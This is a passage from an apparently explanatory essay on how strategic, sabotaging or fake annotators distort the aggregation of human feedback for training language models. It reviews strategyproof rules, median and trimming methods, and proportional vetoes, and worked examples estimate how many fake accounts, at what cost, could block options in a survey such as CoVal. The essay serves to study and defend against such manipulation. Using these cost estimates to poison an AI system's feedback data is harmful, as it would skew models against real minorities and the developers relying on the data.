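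Under averaging, a single liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose the method accepts weights of up to 1, and a hundred annotators each care about accuracy with a weight of only 0.01. One more annotator cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.9 units of accuracy. Answer B has no accuracy, 0.01 units of warmth, and 0.95 units of something nobody cares about, such as bullet points. If everyone reports honestly, A wins with a total of 0.9 to B's 0.01. If the last annotator instead claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1, B's total rises to 0.95 and B wins. The liar gains 0.01, and the other annotators lose a total of 0.9.

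Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude from a case of this kind that one strategic annotator can cause arbitrarily large misalignment. That is correct, but the case depends on letting one person claim as much strength of feeling as the hundred others combined. If each of the hundred cared about accuracy with a weight of 1, it would take 95 such liars to make B win.

### The price of removing the incentive

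A strategyproof method would end these lies, but it can lose much of the achievable reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, there are always cases in which such a method achieves only about $1/k$ of the best policy's total reward.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. The candidates become possible answers to one prompt, each with its own feature. Each voter becomes an annotator who gives a reward of 1 to their favourite, slightly less than 1 to their second choice and almost nothing to the rest. If the RLHF method is strategyproof, it is also a strategyproof voting rule for this election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic strategyproof rule must either let the same voter decide every outcome or limit the possible winners to at most two candidates.

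Both kinds of rule can fail badly. Suppose the fixed voter's favourite answer is everyone else's last choice, and everyone else's favourite is that voter's second choice. A rule that picks the fixed voter's favourite then gets a total reward of about 1, when the other answer would have given about $k$. A rule that only picks between two answers fails when nobody wants either of them.

Choosing the decisive voter by lottery does not avoid the problem. Each annotator may have a different favourite that is nearly worthless to the others, while all share a second choice. Any favourite then has a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice has a total value of about $k$. This case is contrived, though, and the theorem doesn't show how much value a lottery would lose on ordinary questions, where many people have the same favourite.

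Another approach is to tolerate lies and measure how much they achieve. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) count the extra honest copies of a vote that a voter would need to do as well as with the best lie. With $n$ voters and $m$ candidates, this number can be as high as $n-1$ under instant-runoff voting and about $n/2$ under plurality voting. Under the Borda count, where each voter gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, the number never exceeds $m-2$. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a lower maximum for electorates of every size if it treats all voters alike and lets every candidate win some election.

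The result applies to RLHF because Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a single reward model fitted equally to all pairs of answers ranks them exactly as the Borda count does. With four possible answers, the most effective lie adds as much influence as two more honest annotators. The bullet-point lie added as much as about 90, because the averaging method in that example let people claim different strengths of feeling, whereas every Borda ballot carries the same number of points. But a language model chooses among an enormous number of answers, so $m-2$ may exceed the number of annotators, in which case the bound offers no protection.

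### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It first fits a separate set of weights to each annotator's comparisons and draws a region around them that probably contains the true weights. For every combination of weights from these regions, it takes the median across annotators for each feature separately, which produces a set of possible medians. It then finds the lowest score each policy gets under any of these medians, which is the "pessimistic" part, and selects the policy whose lowest score is highest.

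Besides linear rewards, the method requires a box-shaped space of policies, in which the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one. Only the sign of the median matters, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

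Lying doesn't help annotators when the developer takes the median of their weights. If the median weight for warmth is negative and an annotator wants more warmth, their own positive weight is already above the median, so making it larger leaves the median where it was. If the median is positive, they already have what they want. The method would be exactly strategyproof if the developer knew each annotator's reported weights. In practice the developer has to estimate them from $n$ comparisons per annotator, and an annotator with a small positive weight may worry that an error will make the estimate negative. Exaggerating protects against this. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that people may therefore still exaggerate, but that the method's guarantee for the average reward holds even if they do.

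With $d$ features, the most that anyone can gain by lying is proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons halve the limit. The constant is larger if an annotator's comparisons rarely vary some feature. The bound on the loss in average reward is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The second term makes heavy demands on the data. With ten features and a thousand annotators, it stays above 1 until each annotator has made ten million comparisons. The method may do much better than its bound, but the bound gives no assurance for a dataset in which people judge twenty prompts each.

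The box is also a poor description of many real choices. A short answer can hardly be very detailed as well, and answers A and B above force a choice between detail and warmth. In such cases lying can pay even under a median of perfectly known weights:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Emil | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
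| Farah | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Median, all honest | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Median, if Dana reports 0 for warmth | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Dana likes warmth, but she gets the answer she prefers by denying it, and both of the others are worse off.

### What the median does to 49 per cent

Under a majority vote on each feature, a minority gets nothing wherever it disagrees with the rest. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators find warnings before distressing content slightly annoying and give them a weight of −0.1, while the other 49 want them badly and give them a weight of 1. The median is −0.1, so the model never gives a warning, even though the average weight is 0.44 and warnings would have raised the total reward considerably. A minority of 49 per cent fares no better here than one of 3 per cent, however strong its need.

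The example also limits the guarantee of a near-optimal average reward. The proof in the first version of the paper assumes that the median and the mean converge as the number of annotators grows. They do if opinions are spread symmetrically, but with a 51–49 split like this one they stay 0.54 apart however many annotators there are.

### When the majority lies

Preventing exaggeration under averaging doesn't necessarily help a minority either. The Moral Machine was a website where people judged whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million of these judgements from 1.3 million people to infer a list of weights for each person, and proposed averaging the lists to decide new dilemmas. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses the averaging step for a population split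 into a majority and a minority, where the members of each group agree with each other.

Each group's weights are treated as an arrow of length 1, so nobody can claim to care more than others. Only the direction of the average arrow affects decisions. If the angle between the two groups' arrows is $\psi$ and the angle between the average arrow and the majority's is $\varphi$, the minority wins a share $\varphi/\psi$ of the dilemmas on which the groups disagree. The table applies this formula to a minority of 30 per cent.

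| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins if all are honest | If both groups are strategic |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% | 0% |
| 90° | 25.8% | 0% |
| 150° | 12.5% | 0% |
| 170° | 4.3% | No stable outcome |

Even when everyone reports honestly, the minority has less influence than its share of the group, and the shortfall grows with the disagreement. Strategic reporting increases the shortfall, because the majority can always cancel the minority's influence. A 30 per cent minority can turn the average by at most about 25 degrees from whatever the majority reports. The majority therefore reports a view shifted 25 degrees the other way, and the average lands on its true view. If the groups are nearly opposed, one of them always has a reason to change its report, so the reports never settle.

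Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group do not need to conspire if they know the size of each group and the direction of the average. Paid annotators who work alone seldom know either, but participants in a public vote might if running results are published.

Taking the median for each weight removes the incentive to lie in this setting, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also consider *random dictatorship*, which draws one person by lot and follows their view. It is strategyproof, and a 30 per cent minority can expect to win 30 per cent of disputes, whatever the angle between the two groups' preferences. Critics have long objected that it leaves too much to chance. A chatbot could average out the luck by drawing a new person for each answer, but a group of 3 per cent with dangerous wishes would then get its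 way in 3 per cent of answers.

### Influence in proportion to numbers

Kim and colleagues try to approximate random dictatorship using only the pooled results of pairwise comparisons. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite answer. For each answer $i$, they find the rival that does best against it and record the share $u_i$ of people who still prefer $i$. The group that favours $i$ can't make up more than a share $u_i$ of people, because its members prefer $i$ to every rival. The trained model then gives answer $i$ with probability $u_i/\sum_j u_j$.

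A group of share $w$ can lie about how it ranks the other answers in order to lower their $u$ values. Kim and colleagues prove that its favourite's probability after such a lie is at most

$$\frac{u}{u+1-w}\le\frac{1+w}{2},$$

where $u$ is the value for that favourite. The simpler limit on the right looks almost useless, because it allows a group of 3 per cent to get its answer 51.5 per cent of the time. The limit on the left is much more informative.

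| Support for the 3% group's favourite against its strongest rival ($u$) | Highest probability after a lie |
|---|---|
| 3% (only the group itself) | 3% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 90% | 48% |

The method protects well against a small group with bizarre wishes, because the group gets no more than its share if everyone else ranks its favourite last. The higher limits apply only to answers that many outsiders also like, and the group may reach them without lying. Suppose three other groups of equal size all rank the 3 per cent group's favourite second. The answer's $u$ is then 68 per cent. When everyone is honest, it gets a probability of 41 per cent, which is already the limit, so the group can't gain by lying.

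Lying therefore adds much less than the limits suggest. By changing its reports, a 3 per cent group can lower each rival's $u$ by at most 3 percentage points. This raises the probability of the group's favourite answer by at most about 2 percentage points with four possible answers and about 11 with twenty. In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of twenty films, the average gain from one group's manipulation was 6.1 percentage points under ordinary RLHF and less than 0.1 under a variant of the new method that leans slightly towards popular films.

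Random dictatorship gives a stronger version of the guarantee, because it limits every group to exactly $w$, but no method can implement it from pooled comparisons. If three answers are each the favourite of a third of the population, the percentages for every pair can be identical to those from a population in which two thirds favour the first answer and nobody favours the second. A developer could avoid this problem by asking each annotator for their favourite.

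Proportional influence also makes the typical result less popular. In the film test, the method's recommendation beat a randomly chosen film 60 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for ordinary RLHF. But every group's favourite got at least 49 per cent of its proportional share, while some groups got nothing under RLHF.

### Strategists and saboteurs

A strategyproof rule ensures that no one gains by lying, but a saboteur who wants a harmful or simply bad model can still do damage by reporting that wish openly. For example, a rule that always selects one fixed annotator's preferred outcome is strategyproof, but it would give a saboteur in that position complete control. Payments that reward truthful reports, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) study in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, have a similar limit because they work only on people who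 care enough about the money.

Strategyproofness also doesn't cover an operator with many accounts. It rules out gains from one person's lie, but Feffer and colleagues note that a group that lies together can still gain when the median is taken feature by feature. The median's high breakdown point protects it against saboteurs and fabricated respondents, whatever their motives, but helps little on questions that divide people almost evenly. The limit that Kim and colleagues prove also holds for any motive, as long as the fake respondents are trying to promote one answer. If they only want to suppress an answer, the theorem doesn't apply, though they still can't lower that answer's $u$ by more than their share of the respondents.

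Other researchers have designed training methods to withstand saboteurs. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that an adversary can control a fixed fraction of the comparisons, including both the material being compared and the labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat bad labels as rare outliers and allow for them when fitting the reward model. Neither approach is meant to remove the incentive to lie. Bukharin and colleagues also list personal bias, along with ambiguity and lack of training, as a cause of incorrect labels, so their method may also discount sincere fringe respondents.

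## Discarding the most extreme respondents

Methods that treat some labels as outliers usually pick the ones that fit the model worst, but egalitarian training gives those same labels the most weight. Machine-learning researchers ran into this conflict with *distributionally robust optimisation*, a family of training methods meant to protect minorities in ordinary prediction tasks, even when group membership isn't recorded.

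These methods use the *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a case. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all cases. The simplest worst-case method lowers the average over only the worst-predicted share $\alpha$ of cases, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR). No group that makes up at least $\alpha$ of the data can have an average loss above the CVaR, so a low CVaR protects all such groups at once. CVaR equals the ordinary average when $\alpha=1$. As $\alpha$ shrinks to a single case, it becomes the highest loss, and lowering it amounts to maximin.

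### Errors collect among the worst-off

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested two worst-case training methods on COMPAS, a set of criminal records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 cases with each method and with ordinary training, and measured accuracy for white defendants, all other defendants, men and women. Both worst-case methods were less accurate than ordinary training, even for the group with the lowest accuracy, and their accuracy jumped up and down from one round of training to the next.

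To test whether outliers were responsible, the researchers ran five rounds of training an ordinary model and deleting the 200 cases with the highest loss. On the remaining 4,049 cases, the worst-case methods became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, which did little harm to ordinary training but made both worst-case methods inaccurate and unstable again.

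The deletions alone are weak evidence, because they removed a fifth of the defendants for being hard to predict, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have been genuine cases. The flipped labels are better evidence because the researchers knew they were false.

Suppose 2 per cent of labels are false and the model predicts those cases worse than all others. They make up 2 per cent of the data in ordinary training, but a fifth of the worst 10 per cent and all of the worst 2 per cent. In general, a contamination share $\varepsilon$ can fill up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ of the worst-off slice, where $\alpha$ is the slice's share of the data, so errors can take up more of the slice when a designer protects a smaller group. In a value survey, a fake respondent who rejects every likely result would stay in that slice permanently, because the model cannot satisfy them.

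### Trimming first

The remedy in *DORO* is to ignore the highest-loss share $\varepsilon$ of each batch of training data and then train on the worst share $\alpha$ of what is left. In a batch of 1,000 cases, with $\varepsilon$ at 5 per cent and $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, it ignores the 50 worst-predicted cases and trains on the next 95. The ignored cases stay in the dataset, so a case can return to training once the model predicts it better.

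The table shows accuracy for the worst-served group, in per cent, with CVaR as the worst-case method.

| Task | Ordinary training | Worst-case training | Worst-case training after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Blond hair in photographs (CelebA) | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Toxic online comments (CivilComments) | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

Trimming gave the best result on all three, although the margins of error overlap for the comments. On the photographs, worst-case training without trimming also helped the worst-served group, but it cut average accuracy from 95 to 83 per cent.

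In a separate test on the photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group rose as the researchers trimmed up to about 0.5 per cent, then fell as they trimmed more. The smallest of the sixteen groups they tracked makes up about 0.8 per cent of the photographs, so trimming 1 per cent could remove it entirely.

Zhai and colleagues designed their method for data with unknown groups, but they relied on known groups to decide how much data to discard. They compared settings by accuracy for the worst-served group on validation data that recorded everyone's group. They call this an oracle strategy and report that none of the substitutes they tried was satisfactory.

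Their theory has a similar limit. If $\sigma^2$ bounds the average squared loss on clean data, they prove that the loss of a group of share $\alpha$ is at most the larger of three times the trimmed worst-case loss and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

But even without the guarantee, no group of that size can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, because a higher one would push the squared loss of the whole population past $\sigma^2$. The guarantee improves on this bound only if $9\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ is smaller than $\alpha$, so the contamination share must be less than about a ninth of the group's share. The method may well perform better than its guarantee, but for a minority of 3 per cent the guarantee is useful only if contamination is below about a third of 1 per cent, far less than an ordinary opt-in survey contains before screening.

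### Later work on contaminated data

*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends the idea to models that predict how long people will live. In one simulation, the training data were 90 per cent majority, 8 per cent minority and 2 per cent outliers. Each model's score was how often it correctly predicted which of two people would die first, where 0.5 is chance. The standard model scored about 0.55 for the worst-served group. Results from worst-case training without trimming swung widely. Trimming 5 per cent steadied them and brought the score to nearly 0.70.

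The cut was more than twice the share of outliers, so some genuine cases must have lost weight too, yet the minority was preserved. The simulation's design helps explain why. Two features raised the risk of death for the majority. For the minority, one raised it and the other lowered it. For the outliers, both lowered it, and twice as strongly, so the outliers were further from the majority than the minority was. If the roles were swapped, with 2 per cent real people in the outliers' position and 8 per cent fakes in the minority's, the same procedure would tend to discard the people and protect the fakes.

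Results on real medical records were mixed. On breast cancer data with artificial outliers, the trimmed method raised the worst-served group's score from 0.50 to 0.61. On a second dataset, the score rose only from 0.618 to 0.631, a gain smaller than the typical variation between runs, and the error in the survival forecasts grew by about a fifth.

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* that *DORO* does not prove that its algorithm finds the solution its theorems describe. They provide the first efficient algorithm with such a guarantee, against an adversary who inspects the data and replaces a share $\varepsilon$ of it. The error bound is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so quadrupling the contamination doubles it.

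Li and colleagues' worst case, however, lets the features of the data drift by a limited total amount, rather than treating one neglected group as the whole population. For the models they study, the objective then reduces to the average loss plus a penalty on large coefficients, and a group of 3 per cent still counts for 3 per cent of that average. They chose this version partly because objectives such as CVaR can amplify outliers, so their guarantee covers an objective that no longer singles out the worst-off. *Contextures*, a doctoral thesis (Zhai, 2025), concludes that heuristics such as reweighting cases usually fail to work as expected when the population changes.

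### Ignoring z people on a line

The same idea applies to people's answers. In *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions*, Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2025) place $n$ people on a line and let the designer ignore the $z$ people farthest from the result. The egalitarian goal is to minimize the largest distance between the result and anyone who remains. If everyone answers truthfully, the best result is the midpoint of the shortest stretch of the line that contains $n-z$ answers.

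Suppose 99 people answer 7 and one answers 0. The midrange is 3.5, but ignoring the most extreme respondent raises the result to 7. If a second person answers 0, the result falls back to 3.5. Ignoring $z$ people therefore stops $z$ fake respondents in such a population, but one more has as much influence as it would have had under the midrange. The same threshold applies to real minorities. If 90 people answer 7 and ten answer 3, the result is 5 when the designer ignores nine people and 7 when the designer ignores ten.

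Trimming also changes how extreme respondents can gain by lying. Under the midrange they gain by exaggerating, but with trimming they can gain by feigning moderation. Suppose three people answer 0, 5 and 10, and the rule ignores one answer. The two best results are 2.5, ignoring the 10, and 7.5, ignoring the 0. If the rule picks 2.5, the person at 10 can answer 5 instead. The rule then ignores the 0 and picks 5, which is closer to that person's true answer.

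Deligkas and colleagues show that a strategyproof rule can keep the largest distance within twice the minimum as long as $z$ is less than half of $n$. The rule picks the answer in position $z+1$ from the bottom. Any position from there up to $n-z$, including the median, gives the same guarantee.

They also prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a bound below 2. In the three-person example, the smallest possible largest distance is 2.5, so a rule that beat twice that distance would have to pick a point strictly between 0 and 5 or strictly between 5 and 10. In the first case the person at 10 would gain by answering 5, and in the second the person at 0 would. This is because any rule with a finite bound must pick 5 when two of the three answers are 5. Even a forecast of the best result doesn't help, since a rule that used it to beat 2 would have no bound when the forecast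 was wrong.

If the designer may ignore half the people or more, no bound is possible, apart from trivial cases such as ignoring everyone but one. Suppose four people answer 3, 3, 7 and 7, and two can be ignored. Ignoring either pair leaves two people who agree, so a rule with any finite bound must pick 3 or 7. If it picks 7, suppose instead that the four people's true answers are 3, 3, 7 and 10. Only 3 now satisfies two people perfectly, so the rule must pick it, but the person at 10 can answer 7 and get 7, which is closer to what they want. If the rule picks 3 in the first case, the same problem arises when the true answers are 0, 3, 7 and 7, because the rule must pick 7 but the person at 0 can answer 3 and get 3.

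If the goal is to minimize total distance, letting the designer ignore people makes the guarantee worse. Suppose 40 people answer 0, ten answer 6 and 50 answer 7, and the designer ignores the 40 who answered 0. The median rule picks 6, the lower of the two middle answers among all 100. The total distance for the remaining 60 people is then 50, but it would be only 10 if the rule picked 7. When the designer ignores $z$ of $n$ people and $n$ is even, the median's total can be as much as $n/(n-2z)$ times the minimum, which is five times here, and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a better guarantee. All these bounds cover only the people the designer keeps, so those left out may be any distance from the result.

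### Why answers alone cannot decide

Deciding whom to ignore is harder than these models suggest, because the designer wants to ignore fake respondents but still hear minorities. We can explain the difficulty with a short argument about a share $s$ of respondents who all give a particular set of answers.

1. They may be a real minority.
2. They may be fakes, because anyone who knows the answers can submit them.
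3. The rule sees only the answers.

If fake respondents give the same answers as a genuine minority of the same size, the data are identical, so the result must be too. Any protection the rule gives a minority of share $s$ also protects fakes of share $s$, and any trimming that stops those fakes also silences the minority.

If a designer cannot tell whether extreme respondents are sincere, no rule for keeping or discarding them can guarantee an error below a certain size. Suppose 97 per cent of respondents answer 7 and 3 per cent answer 0, and the designer wants the midrange of the sincere answers. The midrange is 3.5 if the zeros are sincere and 7 if they are fake, so any result will be wrong by at least 1.75 in one of the two cases. More data of the same kind would not help. A lottery would not help either, because it would give a sincere minority and fake respondents the same odds.

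Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt (2020) state the general version in *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics*. Two different populations can each produce the same contaminated data, so the possible error depends on how far apart the correct results for those populations can be. To limit the error, a statistician has to assume something about the true population. For the mean, they assume *resilience*, which means that deleting any small share of the population would barely change the mean.

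The population above is fairly resilient under the mean, which moves only from 6.79 to 7 if the 3 per cent are removed, but not under the midrange, which moves from 3.5 to 7. An egalitarian designer cannot easily assume this sensitivity away, because the reason for choosing such a rule was to let a small group make a large difference.

The argument applies only when the minority and the fakes make up equal shares of respondents, so a minimum group size helps if attackers cannot afford enough fakes to reach it. With a minimum of 10 per cent and 1,000 honest respondents, an attacker would need 112 fakes. Zhang and colleagues' agent cost $6.23 per survey, so the attack would cost about $700 plus the price of the accounts. The minimum would therefore add little security, while excluding every smaller minority.

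The second premise also has a limit. To pass for a minority, fake respondents must give answers that some real minority might give. If a rule protects only groups with a plausible set of values, attackers can push the result only where such a group would have pushed it. But the designer then has to decide in advance which values are plausible, and a minority that nobody has heard of won't be protected.

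### Consistency, history and identity

The third premise is the easiest to change, because researchers usually know more about respondents than just their answers. Yet many filters for bad annotators use only the answers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters of this kind on two datasets whose creators had identified spammers by several checks. In one, 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for harmful language. In the other, 207 MTurk workers, 40 of them spammers, had answered questions about their work.

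On the first dataset, two of the filters classified annotators slightly better than a rule that removed nobody, but only when they removed few people, ideally 2 to 4 per cent. No filter beat that rule on the second dataset. Removing more than about 5 per cent of annotators pulled the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators. The filters often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in.

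Most spammers' ratings looked like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, whereas the filters worked best against random clicking. When Fleisig and colleagues added artificial annotators who always gave the most common answer, the two filters based on agreement could not detect them, because anyone who copies the majority agrees with it. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered were usable, and the checks used to identify spammers may have been wrong in some cases. Still, the results suggest that trimming by disagreement fails with ordinary careless respondents, even without a deliberate attack.

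Checking consistency across questions helps identify careless respondents. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates annotators' competence while trying to preserve genuine disagreement, which often follows gender, race, age or region in ratings of offensiveness or politeness. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how much they agree with each other, without needing their demographic details. Two people who answer twenty yes/no questions at random have about a one-in-a-million chance of matching on all of them, so a group whose answers closely match is unlikely to be careless. The group may still consist of fake respondents controlled by one operator, since a program can also answer consistently.

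Records from outside the survey, such as an account with years of ordinary activity, a plausible time spent on each task, or a verified identity, are different because an attacker needs time or money to fake them. Suppose a check of these records passes 80 per cent of a real minority and 10 per cent of fakes. If there are 30 of each, 24 minority members and three fakes remain. The argument above still applies to whoever passes, but the attacker now needs 240 fakes instead of 30 to match the minority's numbers.

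That advantage depends on how many of the minority pass the identity checks. New members and recent immigrants may have no record, and others may refuse to identify themselves. If only 20 per cent of the minority passed, the attacker would need twice as many fakes as there are real members. Identity checks also stop an operator only from inventing people or answering more than once, so a hostile group of real people could still misreport its values.

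The way respondents were recruited also affects how likely an extreme answer is to be bogus. Suppose 1 per cent of honest respondents and half of bogus ones give a particular extreme answer. In an opt-in survey where a tenth of respondents are bogus, about 85 per cent of those who give that answer are bogus. In a panel recruited by home address, where 1 per cent of respondents are bogus, only about 34 per cent of them are. Discarding everyone who gives the answer would therefore remove mostly bogus respondents from the opt-in survey but mostly honest ones from the panel.

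Researchers can use this difference to test the first premise, that the distant group may be a real minority. If 3 per cent of an opt-in sample gives a distinctive set of answers, they can put the same questions to 200 people recruited by address. If the group is a real minority of 3 per cent and its members are as willing as others to take part, about six of the 200 should belong to it, and the chance that none do is 0.2 per cent. Finding none would be a good reason to discard the original group, while finding five or six would be a reason to keep its concerns in the result, even if some of the original accounts were fake.

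## Giving a minority a veto in proportion to its size

A designer who cannot tell a real minority from fakes with the same answers can still limit how much any such group decides. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group of voters a veto that grows with the group's size. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, explain how it works. With $n$ respondents and $m$ options, a group $T$ has

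$$\left\lceil m\,\frac{|T|}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

vetoes, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The group can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside that set. The options that no group can block form the *proportional veto core*.

With 1,000 respondents and 100 options, a group of ten people has no vetoes. A group of eleven has one, because its proportional share of the options, 1.1, rounds up to 2, and the rule then subtracts one. The group can veto only an option that all eleven rank last. If ten people were enough for a veto, a hundred groups of ten could each rank a different option last, and every option would be vetoed. Moulin proved that the core, the set of options that no group can veto, always contains at least one option. He also proved that no rule that treats all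 respondents alike can give groups more vetoes without sometimes ruling out every option.

Under maximin, one respondent can rule out as many as 99 of the 100 options. The proportional veto requires an attacker to add more fake respondents for each additional option they want to block. The table shows the minimum number of fakes needed to block a given number of options on their own when there are 1,000 honest respondents.

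| Fakes | Contamination share | Options they can block |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 53 | 5.0% | 5 |
| 112 | 10.1% | 10 |
| 251 | 20.1% | 20 |

The fakes would have to make up more than 99 per cent of respondents to block every option except their favourite, but blocking one option would still be cheap. The agent that Zhang and colleagues commissioned cost $6.23 per survey to run, so eleven fakes would cost about $69 plus the price of the accounts.

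### What the veto changes

In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, sixty of 100 people rank three options a, b, c, and the other forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote picks a, which the forty rank last. Under the proportional veto, any group of more than a third can veto one option, so the forty block a, the sixty block c, and b remains. The researchers point out that the better choice depends on what the group is deciding. If the options are candidates for president, b will struggle to govern with 60 per cent of the public opposed, but if they are meeting times, most people can attend b.

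Extra respondents can also weaken a real minority's veto. In another of their examples, with four voters and five options, the core contains only one option. When a fifth voter joins and ranks that option last, the core grows to four options, because no voter can block an option alone any more. In the survey of 1,000, a hundred fakes would take away the only veto of a group of eleven. The fakes could give almost any answers, as long as they didn't also rank the group's most hated option last.

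The core often leaves many options. With random rankings, many respondents and few options, about half the options survive on average, so a designer needs a further rule to choose among them. Respondents could take turns striking out their lowest remaining option, but the result may depend on who goes first. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) studies how the order of turns affects the protection people get. Ianovski and Kondratev's alternative has everybody wear down their lowest remaining option simultaneously and at the same speed, so nobody goes first. They also show that respondents can benefit from lying under the core, and that a respondent who judges the surviving options by the worst of them can quickly work out a lie that helps them.

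A group's members must agree on which options are better than the one they want to block. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that every option can be blocked if each member only has to prefer enough other options, even if these differ between members. For example, if one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, the first blocks c, the second blocks a, and together they block b, so no option is left.

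### Adding approval to rankings

Moulin's rule uses only rankings, so it can reject good options and keep a terrible one. Suppose ten people consider eleven options. Each person ranks a different one of the first ten last and approves of the other nine. Everyone ranks the eleventh second to last and disapproves of it. Each person has one veto and uses it on their last choice, so the rule eliminates all ten popular options and selects the eleventh, which nobody approves of.

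Dong and colleagues therefore ask respondents which options they find acceptable as well as how much they like each one. Their aim is to decide which options society can consent to, so any number of options may pass. In their *disapproval veto core*, a group $S$ blocks option $c$ if it meets two conditions:

1. The share of all options that every member prefers to $c$ is greater than $1-|S|/n$.
2. Every member disapproves of $c$.

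The first condition is Moulin's. The second stops people from blocking options they find acceptable just because they prefer others. This rule still accepts the unpopular eleventh option in the example, because it only limits who may block.

Their *approval-weighted veto core* replaces $n$ in the first condition with the number of people who approve of $c$. Widely approved options become harder to block than unpopular ones, and an option that nobody approves of is excluded automatically. The table shows how many disapproving people it takes to block one of 100 options in a survey of 1,000 people. In the last two columns, the disapproving group agrees that 90 other options are better.

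| Number who approve | Ranked last: disapproval veto | Ranked last: approval-weighted | 90 better options: disapproval veto | 90 better options: approval-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 11 | 10 | Impossible | 91 |
| 700 | 11 | 8 | 101 | 71 |
| 500 | 11 | 6 | 101 | 51 |

If fewer than 500 people approve of an option, those who disapprove can always block it together, so every option that passes has the approval of at least half the respondents.

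Compared with the disapproval veto, the approval-weighted rule lets slightly fewer fake respondents block an option, but it takes more of them to dilute a minority's veto. Suppose 700 people approve of an option and eleven rank it last. Under the disapproval veto, a hundred fakes with almost any opinion would cancel the eleven people's veto. Under the approval-weighted rule, extra disapproval never saves an option, so the attacker would need 400 fakes who approve of it.

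### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues compared these rules with others on five datasets. The largest set of real judgements came from CoVal, OpenAI's collection of crowd-written criteria for model answers. CoVal's participants could also flag any of a prompt's four answers as unacceptable, and the researchers treated every unflagged answer as approved. They kept 319 prompts. The other datasets were nine surveys from political elections, 600 simulated votes, 60 votes on who should receive a kidney, and 60 votes on policies for driverless cars based on the Moral Machine.

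The measure of minority protection for an option is the largest factor by which everyone's veto power can be multiplied before some group can block that option. A value below 1 means that a group could block the option with less than its proportional share of vetoes. The table shows in how many votes two simpler rules accepted at least one option that fails a test.

| Dataset | Votes | Majority approval: a minority could block an accepted option | Disapproval veto: fewer than half approve an accepted option |
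|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Simulated | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted rule had no failures of either kind, as its definition guarantees. The simpler rules' failure rates are therefore more informative. In the political elections, typically only 4 per cent of voters approved of the least popular option that the disapproval veto accepted.

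There is less evidence about real minorities than the number of datasets suggests. In the Moral Machine votes, each of 137 countries counted as one voter, so a minority within a country had no separate vote. The options were 100 randomly generated policies, and the researchers inferred which ones each country would accept from its earlier judgements. They also inferred approval in the kidney votes, using the importance that 301 people gave to eight patient features.

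Dong and colleagues assumed that everyone answers truthfully and added no false respondents to any dataset. By a rough calculation, if all 17 raters of a typical CoVal prompt approve of an answer, five fake respondents who rank it last and flag it could block it under the approval-weighted rule, and six could under the disapproval veto. Each account sees only about 2 per cent of the prompts, so an attacker might need around 250 accounts to get five onto a chosen prompt.

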